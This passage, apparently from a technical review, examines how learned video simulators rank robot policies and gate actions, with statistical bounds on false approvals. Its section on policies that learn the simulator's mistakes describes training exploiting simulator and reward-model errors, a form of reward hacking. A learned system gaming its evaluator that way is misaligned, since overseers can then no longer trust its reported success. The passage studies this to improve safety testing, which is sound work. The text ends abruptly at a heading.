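Other teams replay recorded actions instead. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded a policy's actions on a real robot, fed them to their simulator and checked whether the generated video ended the same way as the real run.

Replay is similar to checking a single plan at a gate, but it is easier because the recorded actions can hint at the outcome. A policy that fails to pick up a cup will usually reach for it again. In replay, the simulator receives that second reach as input, which strongly suggests that the first one failed. A gate has no such hint because it must approve or block a plan before any of it runs. The closed-loop method also avoids this leak, because the policy reacts only to simulated images.

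### A perfect ranking can hide a large error

Let rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and sᵢ its success rate in the simulator, with averages r̄ and s̄ over n policies. Researchers report three main measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is

ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

It equals 1 if the pairs lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if there is no linear relation. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures only mistakes in the order:

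MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 )

For each policy, the mean maximum rank violation considers every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in real success rate among those pairs. It then averages these gaps over all policies, so zero means a perfect ranking. The mean absolute error is the average of |sᵢ − rᵢ|, where sᵢ and rᵢ are the simulated and real success rates of policy i. It is the only one of the three metrics that depends on whether the simulated success rates are accurate.

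Take four invented policies:

| Policy | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| B | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| C | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| D | 80 | 95 | +15 |

The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the simulator overstates every success rate, by 22.5 points on average. A developer can still use it to identify D as the best of the four policies. However, if the developer releases any policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time in the simulator, D will be released and will fail one time in five. If the simulator had given C 95% and D 80%, the MMRV would have been 0.10, because C and D would each have a ranking error of 20 points and the other two policies would have none.

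The correlation also depends heavily on which policies are in the test. Suppose three policies succeed 78, 80 and 82% of the time, and the simulator scores them at 82, 84 and 80%. The correlation is −0.5, so the simulator is no help in choosing between them. Adding a half-trained version that succeeds 10% of the time and scores 12% raises the correlation to 0.997, although the simulator is no better at telling the three good policies apart. The MMRV is harder to improve in this way, but it is always low among policies of nearly equal quality, since it can't exceed the largest gap between their real success rates.

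### Errors in both directions

In the Veo study, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Simulated success rates correlated strongly with the real rates but were lower.

The results were similar when the team changed the scene. The team used an image editor to add a toy to a starting picture, recolour the background or replace the object the robot had to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distracting toys would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. Across these changes, the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, from only a handful of points. The simulated rates were again too low. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between policies for the simulator to rank.

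WEAVER's results come from a real one-armed robot and five tasks, including placing a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans into a bowl. People labelled 20 trials per task, some of them 40 seconds long, for a general-purpose policy and an improved version of it. Jain and colleagues compared their simulator, before and after further training on 250 real runs of the same tasks, with Ctrl-World, the video simulator that Bardhan and colleagues retrained on its own output:

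| Simulator | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.55 | 0.215 | 41 |
| WEAVER | 0.56 | 0.155 | 36 |
| WEAVER after training on the tasks | 0.86 | 0.035 | 19 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.87 is the rank correlation of the last version. The ranking is very good, but a typical error of 19 points is too large to decide whether a policy meets a fixed standard. The correlation seems to be based on ten pairs of success rates, from two policies and five tasks, so a simulator that had learned only that pouring beans is harder than stacking bowls would score quite well. Much of the improvement came from 50 real runs per task on the same robot, so an operator who wants comparable accuracy on a new task will probably need to collect real runs of that task first.

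Before this extra training, both simulators tended to underestimate success. One likely reason is that a successful attempt needs everything to go right, and a cup that dissolves halfway through the video can't end up on a plate. A gate that approves only simulated successes would therefore reject many good plans. This bias is not a built-in safety margin, however, because the same drift could also hide a collision by dissolving the object that the arm would have hit.

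Developers also can't assume that the error will always be in the same direction. Ctrl-World's success estimates were too low in WEAVER's tests but too high in a later comparison on different tasks, so raising them to correct the first bias would have made the second worse.

### Grasps that never happened

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that later comparison, which concerns an error that matters more for a gate. Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, in which a gripper closes and an object rises. A simulator trained on them can learn to predict that the object will rise whenever a gripper makes a similar motion. If the gripper misses a block by two centimetres, the simulated block may rise anyway.

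To correct this, the team needed to train the simulator on failures for which there were no recordings. The team took recorded movements, shifted the arm's end position and had the simulator generate videos of the results. There was no real video to compare these with, but people can still spot visible faults, such as an object floating upwards on its own. Annotators marked such faults in about 45,000 videos, and the team used most of these labels to train a second model to detect them. The team then trained the simulator further, rewarding it for videos in which the second model found few faults.

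On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%, according to three annotators who didn't know which simulator had made each video. But the annotators judged only plausibility, and a plausible video can still be a wrong prediction. For example, if the simulator shows a block slipping when the real gripper would barely have caught it, the video has no visible fault. Li and colleagues also note that both models work only on images and can accept a physically wrong interaction when something blocks the camera's view.

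A second test did compare outcomes. Four policies made 240 attempts at three tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator that took the place of the real robot. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each received the recorded movements, and people judged the resulting videos:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in success rate (points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Average signed error (points) | +5.42 | +0.42 |
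| Failed attempts that looked successful | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successful attempts that looked failed | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

The drop from 12.92 to 7.08 points is a difference between two rival simulators, not an improvement in one of them. Some of the difference may arise because DreamTrue's training data included recordings from RoboTwin, whereas Ctrl-World was developed on recordings of a real robot. The reference, RoboTwin, is itself a simulation, so the result does not account for RoboTwin's own errors in simulating real objects.

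DreamTrue's average signed error is close to zero because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancel, so it is good for estimating how often a policy succeeds. Used as a gate that lets a plan run when the video shows success, it would have approved 8% of the plans that fail, compared with 18% for Ctrl-World. Of the 97 plans it would have approved, 12 (12%) failed, compared with 60% of all 240 plans. Letting through 8% of failing plans may be good enough for stacking shoes in a box, but it is not good enough when a plan could injure someone.

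### Why a convincing video proves little

Watching videos takes time, so developers would like an automatic measure that tells them which simulator to trust. Ma and colleagues looked for one in the entries to a public competition with more than 100 teams. They sampled 324,000 generated video segments. A complete attempt at a task consists of 20 to 30 segments, with a policy acting in the simulator throughout, so the sample amounts to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. Three people scored each attempt against a real recording:

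- 3: the right outcome and an accurate video
- 2: the right outcome but visible distortion or unrealistic physics
- 1: the wrong outcome in an otherwise stable video
- 0: the wrong outcome and a video that falls apart

The team then checked how well various automatic measures correlated with these scores across the competition entries:

| Automatic measure | What it checks | Correlation with human score |
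|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Size, lighting and overlap fit a three-dimensional scene | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | The video shows the requested task | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment | Written descriptions of the real and generated videos agree | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | Contact and friction look right to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
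| Photometric consistency | Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | The background stays stable | −0.45 |

The last two have negative correlations because a simulator can score well on them by generating a still picture, which doesn't flicker but ignores every action. A water-loop model that always predicts 70°C has the same flaw. The poor result for interaction quality is more worrying, since contact and friction often decide whether a grasp holds. Ma and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models can't judge physical realism reliably enough to rank simulators.

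The high correlations at the top may partly reflect image quality, which the human score includes. A 3 differs from a 2 only in how good the video looks, so a measure of image quality would correlate with the score to some extent even if it had nothing to do with the verdict. For a gate, the correlation with the outcome alone would be more useful.

The same feature of the scale affects the automatic judge that the team trained to replace human scorers. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time, which the paper calls near-perfect agreement. But scores of 1 and 2 are one level apart and mean opposite verdicts, so an evaluation of this judge as part of a gate would have to count disagreements between 1 and 2 separately.

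Ma and colleagues also measured how the image quality of six simulators changed over 40 seconds. One measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real frames, and lower is better. In the first eight seconds, a simulator based on Stable Video Diffusion scored 143, while the four others without a special memory scored between 216 and 258. In the last eight seconds it scored 419, the worst of all six. A developer choosing among those five by this measure would have picked the wrong one by comparing only short clips. A version of another model that kept the first frame and a summary of earlier ones in memory scored far better throughout, but its distance still tripled, from 41 to 122.

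Good images are also no use if the simulated arm's motion doesn't depend on the policy's actions, because the simulator will then give a careful policy and a reckless one the same verdict. When the team fed the actions to a simulator through cross-attention, a common mechanism, the arm's path matched the real path hardly better than with no action input (0.162 against 0.158, where higher is better). Drawing the planned arm position as a map aligned with the image raised the score to 0.353.

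### The winner's score is too high

All these comparisons used policies that existed independently of the simulator. In practice, developers use the simulator to choose a policy, and choosing it this way distorts the result.

Suppose a team has 20 policies, each of which would succeed in 60% of real attempts. The simulator is right on average, and the team scores each policy on 20 simulated attempts. Luck alone will typically shift a score by about 11 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average 80%, and with 100 policies it would average 86%, but the top-scoring policy will still succeed in only 60% of real attempts. If the team releases any policy that scores at least 80%, each policy has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 65%.

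More simulated attempts reduce this kind of luck. With 200 attempts per policy, the best score averages about 66%. But more attempts don't reduce errors in the simulator itself. For example, the simulator might make blue cups slightly too easy to grip, which would help some policies more than others because of how they approach cups. If such errors average zero across policies but have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 20 equally good policies will score about 79% however many attempts the team simulates. The team will then have picked the policy whose score the simulator inflates most. Repeating the test in the same simulator with new starting scenes won't reveal this, because the new scores will contain the same error.

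If the policies do differ in quality, the one with the highest simulated score still tends to be good, but the simulation exaggerates its lead. Suppose each simulated success rate is the real rate plus an independent error, and both are roughly normally distributed. A policy's expected real lead over the average is then ρ² times its simulated lead, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. With a correlation of 0.87, a policy that scores 20 points above the average in simulation should be about 15 points above it in reality. Developers can use this as a rough correction if they measured the correlation on similar policies.

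### Policies that learn the simulator's mistakes

Training a policy inside the simulator is more dangerous than using the simulator to choose between existing policies, because training creates new behaviour. For example, a simulator might wrongly make a cup rise whenever the gripper comes within a centimetre of it. Policies trained on real robots always close the gripper before lifting, so comparing them might never expose the error. But a policy trained in the simulator and rewarded for lifting cups could learn to leave the gripper open. Its success rate would approach 100% in simulation and fall to zero on a real robot. Researchers call this exploitation. It happens because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that only works because of simulator errors.

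The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. A correlation of 0.87 between simulated and real results on existing policies is no evidence that the simulator will be accurate for a policy trained against it, because that policy may behave unlike any of the existing ones.

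Kang and colleagues' results with the WMPO method fit this warning, since controllers trained on longer simulated rollouts did worse in the test environment. The results don't prove exploitation, because a controller would also learn the wrong things from ordinary drift in the later frames. A clear sign of exploitation would be a simulated success rate that keeps rising during training while the real one falls.

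Training with a learned simulator can nevertheless work on real robots. Jain and colleagues had their policy propose several short movements from the same starting point, used the simulator to predict the result of each, and trained the policy to imitate the best ones. Real-world success rose by 38% on average, within 4% of the result from training on real recordings. Combining the two kinds of data gave a further 11% over real recordings alone. The simulated data required no new robot trials, but the simulator had already learned from the 250 real runs. In the bean-pouring task, success kept rising as the team increased the simulated data from 1,000 to 5,000 segments, so there was no sign at that scale that the policy was exploiting the simulator.

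Several features of the method probably limited the risk. The segments lasted only 2.4 seconds, which left little time for errors to grow. The policy itself proposed the movements, so it learned to favour some of its existing behaviour and had little opportunity to discover something bizarre. The team also discarded any segment whose predicted benefit over the policy's usual behaviour was below a threshold, because the learned reward model that scores the simulated results was unreliable too. It sometimes failed to distinguish a well-placed marker from a badly placed one. A policy can exploit errors in the reward model as well as in the simulator, and the paper calls for safeguards against both.

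A milder use of the simulator is to choose between candidate actions while the robot works. WEAVER predicts the results of four candidates and runs the best, which raised real success by about 14%. With so few candidates, the selection effect is small, roughly half as large as with 20. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster simulator, which generates over 40 frames per second. Choosing actions with it raised the overlap between a block and its target in a pushing task from 0.635 to 0.772. Its success rates for policies on three tasks had correlations of 0.96 to 0.996 with the reference values. But all three tasks, including block pushing, were themselves simulated, so these correlations can't be compared with those from real robots.

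A fast simulator makes it practical to search through hundreds of candidates, but if 500 candidates are equally good, the one it rates highest will on average be overrated by three standard deviations of the simulator's error. The search is still worthwhile if the real differences between candidates are large compared with the simulator's errors, but most of the predicted gain won't materialise if they are small.

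The most reliable remedy is to test the chosen policy on the real robot, in trials that were not used to choose it. Twenty trials are too few to establish a success rate precisely, but a policy with a true success rate of 60% has only a 5% chance of reaching 80% in them, so they would usually expose the false winner in the example. Developers can then add the new policy's real runs to the simulator's training data, so that the next round of training covers the behaviour it scored too highly. This works only where failures on the real robot do little harm.

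Red teaming, a deliberate search for bad behaviour, avoids much of the problem because it uses the simulator to look for failures. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into pictures of the robot's workspace, such as a sharp knife or a person's hand near the objects, paired them with ambiguous instructions, and watched what the policy did in simulation. It then reproduced examples of the unsafe behaviour on the real robot. If a failure occurs only in simulation, the result is a wasted check. As with Ghosh and colleagues' search, finding no failures does not prove that the policy is safe.

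If developers train a policy in one simulator and then use the same simulator to decide whether its actions may run, the gate will share any error the policy has learned to exploit and will approve actions it should block. Robot safety filters that rely on the training simulator have the same weakness. A second video model trained on the same recordings may also share the error, as the models in an ensemble can, but a force sensor in the fingers would detect an empty gripper.

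## Statistical bounds on false approvals

Twenty real trials can reveal that a robot policy performs worse than a simulator predicted, but they are too few to show that a dangerous failure is rare. To put an upper limit on the rate of false approvals, engineers need real runs that resemble the cases the simulator will later approve or block, and a statistical method for calculating the limit from those runs.

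### Counting clean trials

The simplest rule counts. A trial is one proposal from the controller, the gate's verdict and, if the gate approves, the outcome on the plant. Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of ending in a false approval and that the trials are independent. The probability of no false approval in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

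(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. After 20 trials with no false approvals, the rate could still be as high as 14%, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. One false approval raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 4,700 trials in total, without a second false approval.

The trials have to be independent. At one decision every five minutes, the water loop makes 3,000 decisions in ten and a half days. But if false approvals happen mainly in one kind of weather, those days are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten trials without a false approval are still consistent with a false approval rate as high as 26%.

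### A margin from 99 real runs

Counting ignores how close each run came to trouble. An error of 2°C that did no harm at 70°C still shows what could happen near the limit, and split conformal prediction uses such errors to set the safety margin. For the water loop it works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 real runs of one hour each that played no part in training the simulator.
2. Have the simulator predict each run, and record the largest amount by which the measured temperature exceeded the prediction at any of the 60 minutes. This is the run's score.
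3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest, say 1.8°C.
4. Approve a new proposal only if its predicted peak is at most 80 − 1.8 = 78.2°C.

With this margin, a proposal is both approved and unsafe at most 5% of the time. If the new proposal were run, its score could be ranked with the other 99. Assuming that the 100 runs are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds 1.8°C, the 95th smallest of the other scores, only if it takes a rank from 96 to 100, which has a probability of at most 5%. If the gate approves the proposal and the water passes 80°C at some minute, the prediction for that minute was at most 78.2°C, so the new score is above 1.8°C, which happens at most 5% of the time.

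The proof doesn't depend on the simulator's quality, so even the model that always predicts 70°C gets a valid margin. With that model, the gate approves every action if the 95th smallest score is 9°C and rejects every action if it is 11°C. The bound holds in both cases, but the gate is useless because it can't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets out the rule for a robot's safety shield. For n runs and a permitted rate α, the rule takes the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That rank can't exceed n, so a 5% rate needs at least 19 runs and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999. *OpenTwin*, the gate for mobile networks, had 39 calibration segments even in its longer runs, so it could not certify a rate below 2.5%.

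The conformal method needs 999 runs here, compared with 3,000 for counting, because its guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of runs that the engineers might have collected. An unlucky set can give a margin that is too small. With 99 runs and a 5% target, about one team in twenty will get a margin that the true error exceeds more than 9% of the time. A team that wants 95% confidence in its own margin can use the largest of the 99 scores, which, by the 3/n rule, at most 3% of future runs will exceed.

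### One score for the whole hour

A separate margin for each minute would be much harder to certify. If each of the 60 margins could fail 5% of the time, the failure probabilities could add up to 300%. To keep the total at 5%, each margin would need a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,200, which requires at least 1,199 calibration runs.

Scoring the whole trajectory avoids this addition because each run gets only one score. That score already includes the effects of compounding error, steady bias and the correlation between neighbouring minutes. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also gives each trajectory one score, the accumulated violation of its safety condition. It draws the starting states and disturbances independently for every run, which makes the runs exchangeable by design.

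The choice of score affects how much the gate can approve. A large prediction error while the water is at 60°C widens the margin even though it poses no danger. Engineers could instead score only the measured peak temperature minus the predicted peak. The proof still holds, and the margin is never wider than with the original score.

### The rate among approved actions

It is easy to misread the 5%. It is the share of all proposals that are both approved and unsafe, which statisticians call a joint rate. An operator would usually rather know the conditional rate, which is the share of approved actions that turn out to be unsafe. If the gate approves only 20% of proposals, then

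P(unsafe, given approval) = P(approved and unsafe) / P(approved) ≤ 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%

A guarantee that at most 5% of proposals lead to unsafe outcomes allows 50 unsafe outcomes in 1,000 proposals. If the gate lets only 200 of those proposals run, all 50 could be among them, which is 25% of approved actions. Bounds based on counting failures also depend on the denominator. If 3,000 proposals produce no unsafe outcomes and the gate approved 600 of them, the bound is 0.1% per proposal but 0.5% per approved action.

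OpenTwin's guarantee also bounds a joint rate, the probability per decision that an action is both approved and unsafe. In its tests, with a budget of α = 30%, 92.3% of approved actions were safe. Lowering α widens the margin, so fewer actions are approved, which partly offsets the improvement in the conditional bound.

A better remedy is to set the approval threshold before calibrating. Engineers might let the gate approve only proposals with a predicted peak of 77°C or less, and calibrate on 99 real runs that all meet this condition. The gate then approves every proposal in this group if the 95th smallest score is at most 3°C, and none otherwise. By the same proof, at most 5% of the proposals in the group are approved and unsafe, however many proposals fall outside it.

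*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a shield meant to stop a robot from spilling a bottle. The shield's threshold is set using only action sequences that led to a spill, so the ranking argument limits a rate with a different denominator, the share of dangerous proposals that the shield misses. This is probably the most useful rate for a gate, but measuring it requires dangerous examples, and a boiler owner can't overheat the boiler 19 times to collect them.

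When a planner picks the highest-scoring of several trajectories, that trajectory's score is too high, as with robot policies, and a margin calibrated on ordinary runs is too small to correct the error. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates the complete pipeline instead, so each calibration score comes from the trajectory the planner selected. With a target failure rate of 10%, between 93.3% and 96.7% of held-out cases met their certified clearance from other vehicles.

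In the same paper, a better prediction, which already allowed for the worst few possible outcomes, reduced the conformal correction from 1.43 metres to 3 centimetres. The share of trajectories with a certified clearance of zero or more rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. If a gate approved exactly those trajectories, the 10% joint rate would give a conditional bound of 11.5% instead of 14.6%.

### A margin that adapts

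All these margins assume that a new run is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration runs, and the distribution shift caused by a new controller breaks that assumption. Suppose that the simulator's error exceeds 1.8°C in 2% of cool runs and 40% of hot ones. If 8% of the calibration runs were hot, the overall rate is 5%. A new controller that runs hot half the time raises the rate to 21%, even though the simulator and the margin are unchanged.

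Even with the old controller, the runs may not be exchangeable. Hour-long runs that start every five minutes share most of their data, so 99 consecutive runs cover only about nine hours. If those hours come from one mild night, the resulting margin may not hold the following summer.

One response is to keep adjusting the margin. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced an update that raises or lowers the nominal error level after each outcome. OpenTwin applies the idea directly to the margin. Let q(t) be the margin at decision t, and let err(t) be 1 if the prediction error exceeded it (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The next margin is

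q(t+1) = max(0, q(t) + γ(err(t) − α))

where γ sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, a miss widens the margin by 0.475 and every other outcome narrows it by 0.025, so 19 good predictions cancel one miss.

A bound on the number of misses follows from adding up these changes. The maximum with zero can only raise the margin, so every step satisfies

γ(err(t) − α) ≤ q(t+1) − q(t)

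Summing over T decisions cancels all the intermediate margins on the right and leaves q(T+1) − q(1). If no error can exceed B, a miss can happen only while the margin is below B, and it adds less than γ. The margin therefore never rises above B + γ, and since it starts at zero or more, the sum is at most B + γ. Dividing by γT gives

share of misses ≤ α + (B + γ)/(γT)

Every false approval is a miss, so the bound on misses also covers false approvals. It does not assume exchangeability, and it holds even if the plant drifts or an adversary chooses the errors.

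The extra term shrinks slowly, however. OpenTwin measures errors as percentages of the predicted values. If an operator caps these errors at B = 100 and sets γ = 0.5, the extra term is 201/T, which is 0.20 after 1,000 decisions and 0.02 after about 10,000. With α = 5% and a decision every five minutes, the guaranteed bound is 25% after three and a half days and 7% after five weeks. Raising γ to 10 cuts the term to 0.011 after 1,000 decisions, but each miss then widens the margin by 9.5 percentage points, which may block most useful actions for a while.

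A long-run average does not limit the risk of the next decision. If one proposal in 20 is dangerous, a gate can approve every dangerous one and still have a false-approval rate of exactly 5%. False approvals can also cluster. With γ = 0.5 and α = 5%, a quiet spell of 1,000 decisions lowers the margin by up to 25 percentage points, so the margin may be smallest when the first heatwave arrives.

Blocked proposals produce no outcomes, so OpenTwin scores predictions of what the network did instead. The network may have carried on unchanged, which is usually easy to predict. A gate that blocks a long series of unusual proposals can therefore collect good scores, narrow its margin and approve the next unusual proposal without having learned anything about such proposals.

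Later methods adapt faster but don't remove the limitation. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past prediction errors as conditions change, but its guarantee is still a long-run average. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods, but the bound depends on how quickly the right error level moves. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), gradually smaller adjustments let the margin settle at the right value if conditions stay the same. However, a gate with very small adjustments will react slowly when conditions change.

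### The gap between simulator and robot

Roboticists have also tried to bound the simulator's error first and then test controllers against the worst case. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for a small wheeled robot in Georgia Tech's Robotarium and for a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a simple vehicle that can drive and turn. To measure the error, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its state one model step later (0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot, 0.1 seconds for the four-legged one) with the model's prediction.

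The bound is the largest gap in N samples. As with clean trials, if more than a share ε of all gaps were larger, the probability that all N samples missed them would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of further gaps exceed the bound for the wheeled robot, which had 600 samples, and at most 3% for the four-legged robot, which had 100. A larger set of 2,400 samples from the wheeled robot agreed with its bound.

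The team then added a random disturbance, up to the size of the gap, to every step of the simulation. They tried at least ten sets of controllers until they found ones that avoided obstacles in at least 99% of random layouts, again at 95% confidence. On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs of the wheeled robot and all 10 runs of the four-legged one, with no further tuning. These results are encouraging, but by the counting rule, the hardware runs alone do not rule out failure rates as high as 7% for the wheeled robot and 26% for the four-legged one.

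The bound is weakest when extended from one prediction to a whole run. Test runs lasted up to 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout. The random disturbances also tend to cancel out, whereas a steady bias does not. The bound holds for randomly chosen commands, which may differ from those a controller uses to steer between obstacles. A successor paper, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), replaces the single bound with a gap function, so the allowance can be larger where the simulator is less accurate.

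### Adding simulated trials to real ones

More recent work accepts that the simulator is biased and uses a few real trials to correct it. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run each real trial a second time in simulation, with the same object in the same place. They then run many more simulations without a real counterpart. The estimate of real performance is

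average of all simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

For example, if the simulated average is 61% and the robot does 5 points better than the simulator in the paired trials, the estimate is 66%. The method, SureSim, also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

The team tested it on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Reaching the narrower width without simulations would have taken about a third more real trials, so the simulations saved roughly 25% of the hardware work. They still saved about 20% for a second policy, whose real and simulated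 scores had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.72 for the first.

In an easier version of the second policy's test, the correlation was −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. Extra simulations make the formula's first average more precise but don't reduce the uncertainty in the paired differences. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the differences vary less than the real scores only when the correlation is above 0.5. When Badithela and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 50,000 by reusing objects, the interval stopped shrinking at the width set by the paired differences. The two-stage version of SureSim therefore gives 90% of the permitted error to the paired differences and 10% to the simulations. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates fine manipulation, uses the same split.

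A simulator that follows reality closely can reduce the number of real episodes needed much further. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared recorded drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, under the same driving policy. For the closest distance to other road users at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 paired episodes plus further simulations gave as narrow an interval as 807 real episodes. But the simulator rebuilt each drive from its recording, so, as in other replays, it had information that a gate would lack. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals from this method, known as control variates, can miss the true value more often than stated. In their tests, the intervals tended to miss more often as they added simulations.

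Another approach uses simulations only to decide how to weigh the real evidence. The test works like a gambler trying to disprove the claim that a robot fails in 10% of trials. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on each real trial at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so a gambler who reaches 20 units can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

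Betting everything on success multiplies the money by 1/0.9 after each clean trial, so it takes 29 clean trials to reach 20 units, just as in the counting rule. But a single failure loses all the money. Betting half as much takes 56 clean trials, and each failure then adds only about 13 more. The best stake depends on the true failure rate, which simulators can help estimate. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives a short proof that a bad estimate slows the gambler down but doesn't make the game unfair. The tester can also look at the result after every trial and stop at any time.

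The idea builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which produced a single estimate without an interval. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) tested the version with intervals on synthetic data, a humanoid robot following commands, a mobile arm finding a target and a four-legged robot hit by a pendulum. The intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials, and only 10% narrower with ten or fewer.

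Part of that gain can't have come from knowledge of the robots, because Chen and Weng had no matching simulators for the arm and the pendulum test. They used collections of invented probability distributions, and covering many possible values of the mean and variance was enough to improve the stakes. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulator did about as well as much larger invented collections, and better in the first few trials.

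None of these methods gets around the 3,000 trials for a rare false approval. The probability that the plant crosses its limit is at most

P(the simulation crosses) + P(the plant crosses but the simulation doesn't)

Running more simulations can estimate the first probability to any desired precision. The second is the rate at which the simulator misses violations, and only real runs can measure it. Sixty paired trials with no missed violations are still compatible with a rate of 5%, and adding simulations, whether 700 or 50,000, does not change that.

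### Testing a new controller on the old one's records

Running a new controller on the real plant is risky before anyone knows that it is safe. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid such runs by using records of the old controller, which must sometimes vary its actions at random. Their method, Dejavu, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new controller would have been more likely than the old one to produce. If the old controller chose high heater power 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, each high-power decision multiplies a run's weight by five. The weighted average then estimates how the new controller would perform on the real plant.

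Dejavu trains the new controller in a simulator but doesn't use the simulator in this calculation. An inaccurate simulator can produce bad controllers and so increase the real data needed, but it can't invalidate the test. The test uses the same betting method to put an upper bound on the controller's average cost, such as minutes above a limit. Dejavu deploys the controller only if the bound is below a set level.

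Repeated tests must share one allowance for error, because each test, like each retry at a gate, gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass. Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed total allowance among an unlimited series of tests, in portions of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. When a test ends in deployment, they reassign its portion to later tests. In their experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller, including the original one, was at most 10%.

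Dejavu's evaluation consisted of 20 runs on each of three benchmarks. A second simulation stood in for the real plant, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and improved its controllers more than the other safe methods did. One of those methods, SPiDR, deployed every controller without a test and also stayed safe, after its caution had been tuned separately for each benchmark. The experiments therefore support the guarantee but don't show that the test prevented harm.

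This approach needs a lot of data. Dejavu was allowed 1 million real steps on the smallest benchmark, a frozen lake of 16 squares, and 10 million on each of the other two. At one decision every five minutes, 1 million steps would take the water loop nine and a half years. Long runs need especially large amounts of data because the weights multiply. Twelve high-power decisions in an hour would give that hour a weight of 244 million. To limit such weights, Dejavu caps them and keeps each new controller close to the old one. The cap can make a controller look safer than it is, but engineers can check for this in the data.

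If a conventional controller always takes the same action for the same measurements, its records contain no alternative actions, so the method can't evaluate a controller that would choose them. The method also counts a controller as safe if its average penalty is low, which can still allow an occasional dangerous peak. Like most of the bounds here, the guarantee assumes independent runs on a plant that doesn't change, but a boiler runs for months without a reset and slowly wears out.

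## Trials in which a simulator decides what runs

Besides a bound on false approvals, an operator wants to know whether the plant runs better with the gate than without it. Researchers have tested this by letting a gate approve and block actions in trials on a mobile network, a simulated chemical plant and robot arms. The benefit of the simulator varied a great deal.

### A twin that follows a mobile network

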